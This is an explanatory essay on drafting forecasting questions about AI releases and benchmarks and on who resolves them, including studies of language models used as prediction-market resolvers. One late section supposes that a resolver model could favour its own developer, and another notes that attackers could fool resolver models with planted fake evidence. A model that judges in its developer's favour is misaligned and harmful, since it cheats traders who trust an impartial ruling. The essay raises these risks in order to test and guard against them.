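Suppose a hospital pays for Corvid 3 under a contract that ends in December, and would switch to Tarn if Tarn were selling a model newer than Tarn 5. Whoever writes a question for this hospital should first write down the decision to switch or stay, because it determines what "release" has to mean. The hospital needs a model that a business customer can buy, so a demonstration or a preview for 300 testers should not count as a release.

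The second step is to define the event by acts an outsider can observe. "Tarn releases its next flagship" might become "At noon on December 1, Tarn is selling to Canadian businesses, without a waiting list, a model that its documentation recommends over Tarn 5 for difficult work." Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a vaguely worded 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the terms.

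Some events are too broad to define directly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions. The agents' instructions suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether more than ten missiles are fired in 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war".

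Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The question writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future, and the question fails if that person would have to ask what it means. "Will Tarn have the best model in December?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask "best at what?" Metaculus' own AI example is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which does poorly on the test because there is no settled way to tell one kind of AI goal from another.

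A question can pass the test and still be useless, because the resolver may be unable to find out what a clairvoyant would know. For example, only Tarn's employees may know whether Tarn finished training Tarn 6 by December 1. Metaculus therefore also rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This limit is realistic, since Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question to resolve questions carefully by hand with help from AI.

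### A source that will exist

Next, the question's author names the source that will be used to resolve it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market titled "What will be the top AI model this month?" The published rule for one contract required a particular Claude model to be "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on April 30, 2026, but did not name a ranking or an organisation that produces one. The researchers excluded the market from their test of an automated trading strategy because its rule was too unclear to forecast.

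The author also has to decide whether the question is about what the source reports or what is actually true. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, it is about what is true unless the author stresses otherwise. If the source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with an equivalent. An author who wants a question to resolve by one leaderboard's ranking, even if that ranking is wrong, has to say so in the criteria. The hospital cares about what is true, so its question might name Tarn's sales page as the first source and Tarn's written replies to customers as the fallback.

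Bosse and colleagues warn against sources that may never appear. Their example is a question on whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm. Such firms may never publish that figure, and if one does, the figure will probably come months late. A regular publication is safer, but the question writer should still open it and find the current value before relying on it.

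Metaculus also advises against making a question depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. This is a strong argument against asking whether a company will "announce" artificial general intelligence.

### Dates, names and near misses

An AI question usually needs three dates: when the event must happen, when the evidence must be public, and when anyone may first resolve the question to No. The hospital's question could require the model to be on sale on December 1, accept evidence until December 8, and resolve to No only from December 9.

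The third date also discourages premature proposals. UMA's *What is P4* explains that a proposal about a football match is too early until the match ends, even if one team leads by 100 points with ten seconds left. An AI market has no comparable end point unless its author specifies one.

Questions about a first occurrence also need a start date. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already added one, and the question resolved as ambiguous. The same could easily happen with a question on whether any model will reach a given score on a test.

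The fifth step is to fix the small details:

- The time zone. Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time if the author names none, while Polymarket's AI markets normally use Eastern time.
- The threshold. "At least 90 percent" and "more than 90 percent" differ when a model scores exactly 90, and the criteria should specify whether 89.96 counts as 90.0.
- Ties, including whether two winners both count.
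- Names. A product should qualify by what it does or where it sits in the company's range, so that a new name doesn't change the answer.
- Withdrawn benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The criteria should specify which earlier score counts if the maintainers take a benchmark down.

The author should then list outcomes that would almost qualify and decide each one by going back to the original decision.

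| What Tarn does | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the new model as Tarn Nova | Yes | The hospital doesn't care about the name |
| Opens a waiting list on November 28 and starts selling on December 4 | No | The hospital has to decide on December 1 |
| Sells only to American businesses | No | The hospital is in Canada |
| Starts selling on November 20 and stops on November 27 | No | The hospital couldn't buy it |
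| Sells a minor update that its documentation recommends over Tarn 5 | Yes | The criteria don't measure the improvement |

As the last row shows, a minor update would meet these criteria. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the common faults of technical forecasting questions. If the hospital wants a real improvement, the author should add a minimum score on a test that matters to its staff.

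### When to annul

A question should be annulled only if an assumption behind it fails, for example if the contest never takes place. If the contest goes ahead and no AI enters, the answer is No.

Annulment can bias a forecast when it is more likely after one answer than the other. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of reaching 95 percent on a benchmark this year. In half of the cases where a model succeeds, the maintainers retire the benchmark early because it has become too easy, and the question is annulled. That leaves a 20 percent chance of a scored Yes and a 60 percent chance of a scored No. Forecasters who care about their scores should then answer

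0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 25%,

although the chance of the event is 40 percent. Counting the highest score published before the benchmark closed avoids the problem.

Metaculus warns of a more extreme version, in which a question has no clear way to resolve to No. An author might ask whether Tarn trained its model on stolen code, and annul the question if nobody can prove it either way. If innocence can't be proved, forecasters are scored only if the question resolves to Yes, so their best forecast is 100 percent however unlikely the theft is. The question can resolve to No if it instead asks whether a court will find by a certain date that Tarn used stolen code.

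### Asking others to break the draft

Question writers know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether their wording is clear. Bosse and colleagues therefore had separate AI agents check each draft. One judged whether the question was worth forecasting, another whether reasonable people could disagree about the answer, and a third whether an agent could find the answer when the time came. A draft needed the top rating from all three. The system wrote 14,073 drafts, and 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

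Some weak questions still got through. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions that passed and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In a separate sample of 100, an expert found three that should have been annulled, all for lack of data. The named sources for two of them did not publish the necessary figures, and a US government shutdown had halted data collection for the third. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that an author short of time should check the source first.

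People can run a similar test without any software. The author invents five or six possible outcomes, including near misses, and asks several readers to resolve each one independently, using only the criteria. If the readers disagree, the author needs to rewrite the line that divided them. It also helps to ask one reader to argue for Yes and another for No, as traders with money at stake would.

This testing has to happen before the question opens. Metaculus strongly discourages later changes because they can alter the meaning of existing forecasts. Its administrators may still clarify a question that has only just opened, or add detail that leaves the meaning largely intact. Otherwise, they often have to annul the question.

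### Redrafting the Olympiad question

Manifold's main Olympiad market was on whether an AI would "get gold on any International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025, and its resolution depended on Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledging success. A question writer can test a better version line by line against the July 2025 results. Each line should give a clear answer for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's results separately, because in another year only one company might have reported.

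The new question is based on Yudkowsky's forecast about whether the technical capability would exist, so it doesn't require the developer to release the system.

*The event.* Neither company meets the condition "An AI gets a gold medal," because the Olympiad gives its medals to students. Both meet the condition "An AI system scores at least the lowest mark that earned a student gold," since each scored 35 points, which was enough. The qualifying mark changes from year to year with how well the students do, because about 8 percent of contestants receive gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

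The new line doesn't specify who awards the points. Google DeepMind's result clearly qualifies, because the Olympiad's coordinators marked it. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's and had to agree on every score. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports an objection from Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that this grading had not followed the official marking guidelines. A rule based on credible reporting wouldn't settle the dispute. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* credited OpenAI's model with "a gold-medal score", but the article was based on interviews with the company's own researchers.

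Accepting only official marks would be clear, but it would exclude a real achievement if the organisers declined to mark it. The new version therefore uses the coordinators' marks if they exist, and otherwise accepts marks from three former medallists with no ties to the developer. OpenAI's result counts if its graders met that condition.

A question that uses the phrase "without human help" needs to define help. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that Gemini had received a collection of solutions to mathematical problems and some hints on approaching Olympiad questions, which a trader holding No could call help. The question should allow anything prepared before the exam and forbid help with particular problems once it starts. Under that rule, Gemini passes, and so does OpenAI's model, which according to Willison's copy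 of the announcement worked from the official problem statements without tools or internet access.

IT-Online reports that Google DeepMind's 2024 systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, the silver standard. The systems used specialist formal languages, and people had to translate the problems into them. Under the new line, a similar system wouldn't count even if it scored full marks.

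A rule of "one attempt per problem" might exclude Gemini, which explored several solution paths at once, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad*. The rule should instead require one submitted solution per problem, chosen by the system, so that nobody else picks its best answer.

*Dates.* The new version specifies the 2025 contest and requires the developer to have finished training before the first exam, to prevent the argument that AdamK and Eric Neyman had over old problems. Results must be published by the end of August, which covers both companies' announcements.

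The whole question now reads:

> Will an AI system reach the gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad? This question resolves to Yes if an AI system scores at least the lowest mark that earned a student gold in 2025. Its developer must have finished training it before the first exam began, but doesn't have to release it. The Olympiad's coordinators decide the score. If they don't mark a system's work, a unanimous score from three former medallists counts, provided that none of them works for the developer or has a financial interest in it. The system has two sessions of four and a half hours and submits one solution per problem, which it selects itself. It may use material prepared before the first exam. Once that exam begins, nobody may give it hints, solutions or translations. The developer's public statements settle how it trained and ran the system,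 unless the organisers contradict them. Results count if they are public by 23:59 UTC on August 31, 2025. If no result qualifies by then, the question resolves to No. The question is annulled only if the Olympiad doesn't take place or awards no gold medals.

On the reported facts, this version would have resolved to Yes on July 21, 2025, whether or not OpenAI had taken part.

The author of a redraft written after the results knows which near misses occurred, so the 2026 contest is a fairer test of the new wording. Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks that July, but they received the problems after the students had taken the exam. With the year changed, the criteria allow this if training had finished beforehand and nobody helped the systems. The resolver would have to rely on the companies' statements on both points, which become less reliable the longer after the exam the companies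 receive the problems. A stricter version would require the developer to give the organisers, before the exam, a fingerprint of the finished model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

### Precision and relevance

Every added condition makes a question easier to resolve but can move it further from what people wanted to know. In a comment on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, a reader said that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the obvious answer because of a technicality. The reader also thought Manifold's markets were far too vague, but that many people wouldn't bother to write a market if it had to be as precise as a Metaculus question.

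In 2022, Christiano had to define the hardest problem at an Olympiad to forecast whether an AI would solve it. The text that Manifold reproduces defines it as problem 6, or problem 3 in certain cases that depend on the branches of mathematics involved. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing the exam, but thought it better "to commit to a procedure". The procedure could select the wrong problem in an unusual year, but it avoids a later dispute over which problem counts.

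Question writers can instead write fewer rules and state the question's intent. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing all the details in advance with stating general principles and having a procedure for deciding the details later. The second approach handles surprises better, such as a model called Fable, but makes the forecast depend more on who decides. Most AI questions can combine the two by giving criteria for the foreseeable cases and a sentence stating the question's purpose, which the resolver may use only where the criteria leave a gap.

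Precision doesn't seem to put traders off. Mahrous and Di Pietro scored Polymarket markets, giving one point each for naming a source, a date and a figure, and subtracting one for vague phrases. Trading volume reached $1,000 in 83 percent of the markets that scored three and 50.5 percent of those that scored zero, though subject matter may explain part of the gap. Markets with longer descriptions had less trading, after adjusting for subject and launch date, and markets with harder-to-read rules had more disputes. An author should therefore cut any condition that doesn't change the answer in a plausible case.

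### Several questions on one milestone

Metaculus recommends a set of specific questions when no single question is both precise and relevant. This approach would have suited the 2025 Olympiad. The prices in the table are invented, but the answers follow from the July results.

| Question about the 2025 Olympiad | Price before the contest | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does any AI system reach the gold score? | 70% | Yes |
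| Does a model that the public could already use reach it? | 40% | No |
| Does a model that was already open source reach it? | 25% | No |
| Does any AI system solve the hardest problem? | 10% | No |

Anyone can use an open-source model, so each of the first three questions is harder to satisfy than the one before. Prices of 70 and 40 percent on the first two imply a 30 percent chance that some laboratory will have a gold-standard system that the public can't yet use. They also imply a 57 percent chance (40 divided by 70) that, if any system reaches gold, a public one will. If the open-source question stood at 45 percent, above the 40 percent for any public system, at least one price would have to be wrong.

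This works only if the questions share their graders, dates and rules on human help, and differ in one condition at a time. Manifold's and Polymarket's Olympiad markets differed in several conditions, so nobody could tell what the gap between them measured. Averaging the prices doesn't help, because the average of these four, about 36 percent, isn't the probability of any particular event.

The fourth question measures something outside the sequence, because a system could solve the hardest problem and fail several others. In July 2025, a reader of the whole set would have learned that laboratories had reached the gold standard, that the public couldn't yet use such a system, and that AI still couldn't solve the hardest problem.

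Metaculus can put related questions on one page, which makes contradictions easier to spot. But it treats each question as independent, so the forecasts can still disagree and readers have to check for themselves. Grouping also doesn't prevent one bad mark from affecting all four questions if they rely on the same graders.

### Does better drafting prevent disputes?

Wen and colleagues suggest that disputes have little to do with wording. If so, careful drafting would be largely pointless. They gave four AI models the rules and timestamps of Polymarket markets and asked which markets traders would later dispute. The models first saw twelve worked examples, nine of them disputed. The test used 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones chosen at random, so guessing would be right half the time.

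The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time and identified only a third of the disputed markets. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54 percent, Qwen Max 47 and GPT-4o 40. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and slow confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules doesn't appear to be decisive.

The result shows that nobody should expect to predict disputes by reading the rules. Wording could still matter a lot, because even a large effect would be hard to detect this way. Suppose half of all markets have loose wording, and loose wording doubles the risk of a dispute. Two thirds of disputed markets would then be loosely worded, but so would about half of the undisputed ones. A perfect judge of wording who predicted a dispute for every loosely worded market would be right only 58 percent of the time. Loose wording causes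 trouble only when something borderline happens, which can't be predicted from the rules.

Premature proposals lower the possible score further. Of the votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54 percent ended in "too early". Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* puts the share at more than 80 percent of disputes as of August 2025, without showing its data. If these disputes had nothing to do with wording, a judge who spotted all the remaining disputed markets and never raised a false alarm would score 73 percent with the first figure and 60 percent with the second. Claude's 57 percent looks much better against a maximum of 60. But some premature proposals result from poor drafting. In the NASCAR dispute, a sentence saying whether the result was final before the inspection could have saved a proposer $30,000.

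Because the comparison group was chosen at random, the disputed markets covered different subjects from the undisputed ones, so the test also can't separate the effect of a question's wording from that of its topic. A clearly written question about a ceasefire may be at greater risk of dispute than a sloppy one about a tennis match.

GPT-4o was right in only 40 percent of the 1,098 cases, so reversing its answers would have given 60 percent, better than any of the four models. Luck would almost never produce so low a score with that many cases, so the rules must contain some information about disputes. By my calculation, GPT-4o predicted disputes for 46 percent of the undisputed markets but only 26 percent of the disputed ones. It may have predicted disputes where the language was vague, while many disputes came from hasty proposals in markets with simple rules. Polymarket Guide reports that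 most premature proposals concern sports, weather and crypto prices.

Because Mahrous and Di Pietro matched markets by topic, their study comes closer to isolating the effect of drafting. Markets that named an identifiable source had 27 percent lower odds of a dispute than those that didn't. Markets with at least one clause for an unusual case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those markets, the ones with fuller coverage had much lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suspect that question writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clauses mark risky questions rather than cause disputes, and a question that covers one unusual case but ignores the rest may be at higher risk of a dispute.

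These are associations, and careful question writers may also choose easier questions. The evidence on annulment is weaker still. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of their system's questions need annulment, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus. But their margin of error runs from 1 to 8 percent, and their questions all resolved within about three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades, leaving far more time for problems to arise. The drop in disputes after UMA introduced its whitelist suggests that better proposers can also prevent disputes without any change in question wording.

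Nobody appears to have run an experiment that randomly assigned questions to careful redrafting. Metaculus could do so with a fairly small sample. If 8 percent of ordinary questions are annulled and redrafting halves that rate, about 550 questions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Polymarket would need about 15,000 markets in each group to detect a halving of its 0.31 percent dispute rate.

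Even that trial would miss mismatches between the title and the criteria. An author can look for those before anyone places a bet by showing some readers only the title and others only the criteria, then asking both groups to resolve the question for the same hypothetical outcomes. Any outcome that the two groups resolve differently reveals a mismatch.

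## Choosing who decides the outcome

Even a carefully written question leaves some cases to judgment, so its author also has to choose who will judge them. The resolver should be able to handle unclear wording, have no bet on the answer, cost little, and decide quickly. Traders should also be able to appeal a mistake. No resolver in use today meets all five conditions.

| Resolver | Unclear wording | Independence from traders | Cost | Speed | Appeal |
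|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange staff | Good | Fair, though the exchange has its own interests | Salaries | Hours | Only if the exchange agrees |
| Token voters | Poor when the rules point to no answer | Poor | Two $750 bonds to force a vote | Four to six days | None after the vote |
| Named expert or panel | Best | Depends on who serves | High | Days to months | Only if the question provides one |
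| Automatic data feed | None | Good, unless traders can move the source | Almost nothing | Seconds | None |
| Language models | Uneven | Good, but their developers may have an interest | From about half a cent an answer | Minutes | Easy to add |

### Kalshi's staff and its committee

Kalshi's markets team decides how its contracts resolve. Traders can send a "Request to Settle", but the team treats this as a suggestion, according to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

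Kalshi can pass a difficult case to its Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of them public directors (board members from outside the company). They have 24 hours to decide, and their decision is final. Members can't vote on a matter in which they have an interest, a restriction that UMA doesn't place on its token holders.

Only Kalshi can start a review of an outcome, and only before it pays out. Under Kalshi's rulebook, a trader accused of misconduct gets a hearing, the right to call witnesses and an appeal to another committee. A trader who thinks Kalshi got an outcome wrong has none of these rights and, as Shepstone reports, can only send an email or complain on Discord.

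Traders sometimes get a settlement changed by complaining. In January 2026, Kalshi wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. Some traders had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, but Kalshi only refunded their stakes. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reports that Kalshi paid them the full dollar after a post about the case went viral, eventually drawing more than a million views. In a 2025 dispute over the Oscars' television audience, Kalshi stood by its decision and the traders got nothing. A complaint about a small market on an AI benchmark is unlikely to get as much attention as the football post did.

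Kalshi also has interests of its own. Its 2025 rulebook let an affiliated company trade on the exchange for profit. The affiliate had to operate separately and could not see settlement information, but at least one Kalshi employee sat on its board. No evidence suggests that the affiliate influenced an outcome. The Massachusetts attorney general objected more generally that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and is not an independent intermediary.

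When nobody can establish the outcome, Kalshi may pay out at the last traded price, as it did in the Cardi B market. If it considers that price unfair, the committee divides the money. In March 2026, Kalshi extended this approach to contracts whose main subject dies, which it can now settle at the last price before the death (DeFi Rate, *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*). The new rule could apply to a market on whether Tarn's chief executive will resign.

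### Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold

Polymarket has two platforms, and a different group decides outcomes on each. Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* describes the American platform as an exchange registered with the CFTC. Its Markets Team decides outcomes, according to Shepstone. On the international platform, the team writes clarifications and UMA's voters decide outcomes, so only traders on that platform can force a vote by posting bonds.

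The difference may be smaller than it looks, because once staff on either platform have issued a clarification, their reading is likely to prevail. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case in which UMA's voters had overturned a Polymarket clarification.

People who trade through another company's app may not know who resolves their markets. As of April 2026, Robinhood and Coinbase passed these trades to Kalshi, so Kalshi resolved the markets.

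Metaculus and Manifold can cancel a question when nobody can settle it. Kalshi and UMA's voters instead split the dollar payout between Yes and No, which is a less clean way to cancel. Forecasters on Metaculus lose only points if a question is decided wrongly. Manifold's moderators let any defensible decision by a market's creator stand, so a trader in a loosely worded market needs to know how the creator is likely to interpret the wording.

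Named experts may know the subject far better than most token holders, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did in Manifold's main Olympiad market, but that market took months to resolve. A market author who relies on experts should set them a deadline and name substitutes.

### Automatic data feeds

Data feeds suit questions whose answer is a published number. For its contracts on crypto prices, Kalshi takes a reading every second for the final minute, discards the 12 highest and 12 lowest, and averages the other 36. If someone pushes the price up for the last ten seconds, those ten readings will probably be among the 12 highest that Kalshi discards. An ordinary average over the same minute would rise by a sixth of the price increase.

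A data feed can't deal with a badly written contract. In August 2025, a Kalshi market on how many points the 49ers would score listed the San Francisco Unified School District as its source. Kalshi called this a display error and corrected it after a journalist pointed it out. Anyone reading the page could tell that the source was wrong, but a program that looked up the score there would have failed.

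### Language models compared with UMA's voters

Language models can read both the rules and the news, so they might combine the speed of a data feed with some of a person's judgment. Wen and colleagues tested whether these models could replace UMA's voters. They asked five models to search the web and work out the correct resolution of 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that had since resolved. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

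| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are effectively tied, since only four markets separate first from third. Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the answer is right. The search version of GPT-4o was much more consistent than the ordinary version but agreed with UMA less often.

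Agreement with UMA is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts UMA's mistakes as correct answers. In the Ukraine minerals market, a model that read the rules correctly would have been marked wrong because the voters had misread them. If UMA got 5 percent of the 259 markets wrong, a model that agreed with it 89.6 percent of the time could have been right in anywhere from 85 to 95 percent of them.

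The most useful cases are the 27 markets in which DeepSeek and UMA disagreed. Independent judges could read the rules and evidence for each market and decide which answer was right, without knowing the source of either answer. Until then, the study can't show whether a model would have stopped a captured vote or made new mistakes.

Many of the 259 cases may also have been easy. Traders often dispute a proposal because it came too early, and the answer may be widely reported by the time the market resolves. Even the 71 percent is hard to interpret, because always answering No might do about as well. Most of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolve to No, although the share among disputed markets may differ.

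Later reporting could have raised the scores too. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but they describe no filter that enforced this, and the outcomes were already public when they ran the test. A model searching for Zelensky's suit could have found an article about how Polymarket resolved the question. It might have ignored the article as instructed, but nobody can tell from its answer. Researchers could test the models fairly by giving them a copy of the web saved before each vote, or by asking them about disputes that were still open.

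Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a similar overall score on a broader set of markets. Chainlink, which sells oracle services, used GPT-4o to resolve 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in volume. GPT-4o matched the official result 89.3 percent of the time overall, and 99.7 percent of the time in sports, 85.0 percent in crypto and 84.3 percent in politics. The system had trouble with time, for example when counting how often Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin in March. Markets on AI with strict deadlines could cause the same trouble.

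### Three models voting together

If models made different mistakes, a vote among several of them would remove many errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025. Kalshi had resolved 59 percent of them to No. The study used Kalshi's resolutions as the answer key, so this test too measures agreement with a resolver.

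Kota used DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, which were given to all three models. A filter removed anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. This is a better safeguard than a prompt instruction, but it could still let through a report of the resolution itself. Each model then had to answer Yes or No and state its confidence.

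| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls the gain statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods with one another, not with DeepSeek.

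Voting helped so little because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. If three models were each right 82 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 0.6 percent of questions. These three were all wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, or 9.6 percent. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

The models in Kota's study changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That net loss of two can't explain why the method with discussion got 81 fewer questions right than a simple majority, so the counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models seem to have done worse before the discussion began. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent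 for unanimous answers in the version without discussion. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether discussion helps.

### When to ask a person

Kota's most useful result is a rule for deciding which questions to send to human reviewers. A question resolves automatically only if all three models agree and their average confidence is above 0.91, the median in the study. In the study, 563 questions (47 percent) met this standard, and the models got 97.9 percent of them right. The other 626 would go to reviewers. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time, and high confidence didn't help.

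If a careful human resolution takes 13 minutes, as it did for Bosse and colleagues, the rule saves about 122 hours of work and lets through 12 wrong answers. That 2 percent error rate might be acceptable for play money, but it is high for a market with millions of dollars at stake. New questions could produce more errors, because Kota chose the threshold using the same questions that tested it.

The rule would probably cover fewer AI questions. The weighted vote was right on 93 percent of sports questions, but only 58 percent of company questions and six of the ten science and technology questions. The company figure is based on just 50 questions, so the true rate could be more than ten points higher or lower, but even the upper end is well below the sports figure.

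In Kota's examples of these failures, the correct answer was always Yes and the models answered No. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten articles that didn't mention Powell as a host, and all three models treated this as evidence that he hadn't hosted. The same could happen if Tarn released a model with a short note in its developer documentation and no press release. Kota proposes letting models answer that they don't have enough evidence, which would send such cases to a person.

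UMA has already built a resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot, that can answer "too early". Kota says it costs about half a cent per question, but gives its accuracy as roughly 90 percent in one place and 78 percent in another. The bot checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices, which may catch careless errors but also gives traders a way to influence it. If the bot defers to the price during a dispute, it relies partly on traders' guesses about how it will rule.

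Attackers could also publish false evidence. If the models share a search engine, one convincing fake announcement reaches all of them. Kota suggests that a fake that fooled only two of the three models would at least make them disagree, which would bring in a person. The test did not include such attacks.

All of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old. Current models can search more thoroughly and would probably make fewer mistakes reading rules. But they still can't find a document that nobody has published, and a high rate of agreement with UMA's or Kalshi's decisions still wouldn't prove that the models were right.

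### Models that judge their own developers

AI markets create a conflict of interest that football markets don't. Suppose a model made by Tarn has to decide whether Tarn 5 counts as artificial general intelligence, or whether Corvid 3 does. The model's training data may have included Tarn's descriptions of its own products. Tarn could also update the model after the market opens and before the decision, and the company would gain far more from a favourable ruling than most traders could win.

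Wen and colleagues did not test for this bias, and neither did Chainlink or Kota. A simple test would be to give a model 200 invented disputes with all the evidence supplied, then repeat them with the names of the companies, Tarn and Corvid, swapped. An impartial model should give the same answers both times. If the model changed 14 answers, 12 of them in its developer's favour, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 1 percent of the time.

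The easiest remedy for a question about one company is to exclude that company's models. Its rivals' models may have the opposite bias, so the resolver should use models from several developers and send any disagreement to a person. Exclusion doesn't work for a market about which company has the best model, because nearly every developer of a capable model is a contestant.

In either case, the platform should lock the model versions and prompts before trading opens, so that no developer can adjust its model to the dispute. It should replace company names with neutral labels where the evidence allows, and publish each model's sources and reasoning. Human reviewers without bets or ties to the companies should check a random sample of unanimous answers, because Kota's 114 unanimous errors show that agreement among three developers' models is much weaker confirmation than it appears.

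### What American regulators require

Kalshi and Polymarket US are designated contract markets, exchanges that the CFTC registers and supervises. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* identifies three of their legal duties as especially relevant. The exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". They must be able to use surveillance and enforcement to prevent manipulation and disruptions of cash settlement. They must have rules that protect traders from abusive practices. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* adds that they must monitor trading in real time.

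CFTC staff issued further guidance to exchanges on March 12, 2026, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. But an exchange normally certifies that its own new contracts meet the requirements, so it is the first to judge whether traders could rig a leaderboard or one executive could decide a release date.

None of these three duties gives a trader an appeal against a particular outcome, and the CFTC stayed out of the Cardi B dispute. It can overrule an exchange on other matters, such as whether contracts remain in force. In July 2026, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule forcing the liquidation of certain contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and required Kalshi to honour the open trades.

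Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a reporting system that starts on January 29, 2027. This should make it easier to find out whether someone involved in a resolution had a bet on it, at least on American exchanges, but it won't identify the owners of UMA's tokens.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving "enumerated activities", as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports. By law, these activities include war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal acts, so the rule would not normally cover a market on an AI release. The June draft, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would have made reliable settlement a factor in reviewing such contracts,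 according to Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*. The final version may differ. The CFTC proposed that the rule take effect 60 days after publication, according to the law firm Cahill, so it is unlikely to apply before February 2027.

### A resolver for a release date

Exchange staff should decide whether Tarn released its model on time, using language models for the first search of the evidence. That evidence is public, and good criteria leave little to interpret, so the exchange doesn't need to pay a panel of experts.

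After the deadline for evidence, models from three developers other than Tarn would each look for a qualifying release and cite the page that proves it, or report that they lack enough evidence. A staff member would check a Yes against Tarn's website. Because models tend to treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened, the staff member should check a No more carefully, searching Tarn's developer documentation and sales pages for a quiet launch that happened by the deadline.

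The exchange would then publish its proposed answer and wait 24 hours before paying out. Any trader could object by citing a specific rule and piece of evidence, and three reviewers with no position in the market would rule on it. A small refundable deposit would deter pointless objections without excluding people who can't risk $750.

### A resolver for a leaderboard rank

A program should resolve a market about Arena's leaderboard. At noon, it would save the table, and a second organisation would save its own copy. If the copies match, no one needs to interpret anything. Staff would step in only if the copies differ or the site is down, and they would follow the fallback in the market's criteria.

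Payment should wait two days. If Arena announces within that time that it has removed dishonest votes or corrected an error in the noon ranking, the corrected ranking should count. The criteria have to include this rule from the start, or applying the correction would change the contract after people have traded on it. Later votes and ordinary updates should not count.

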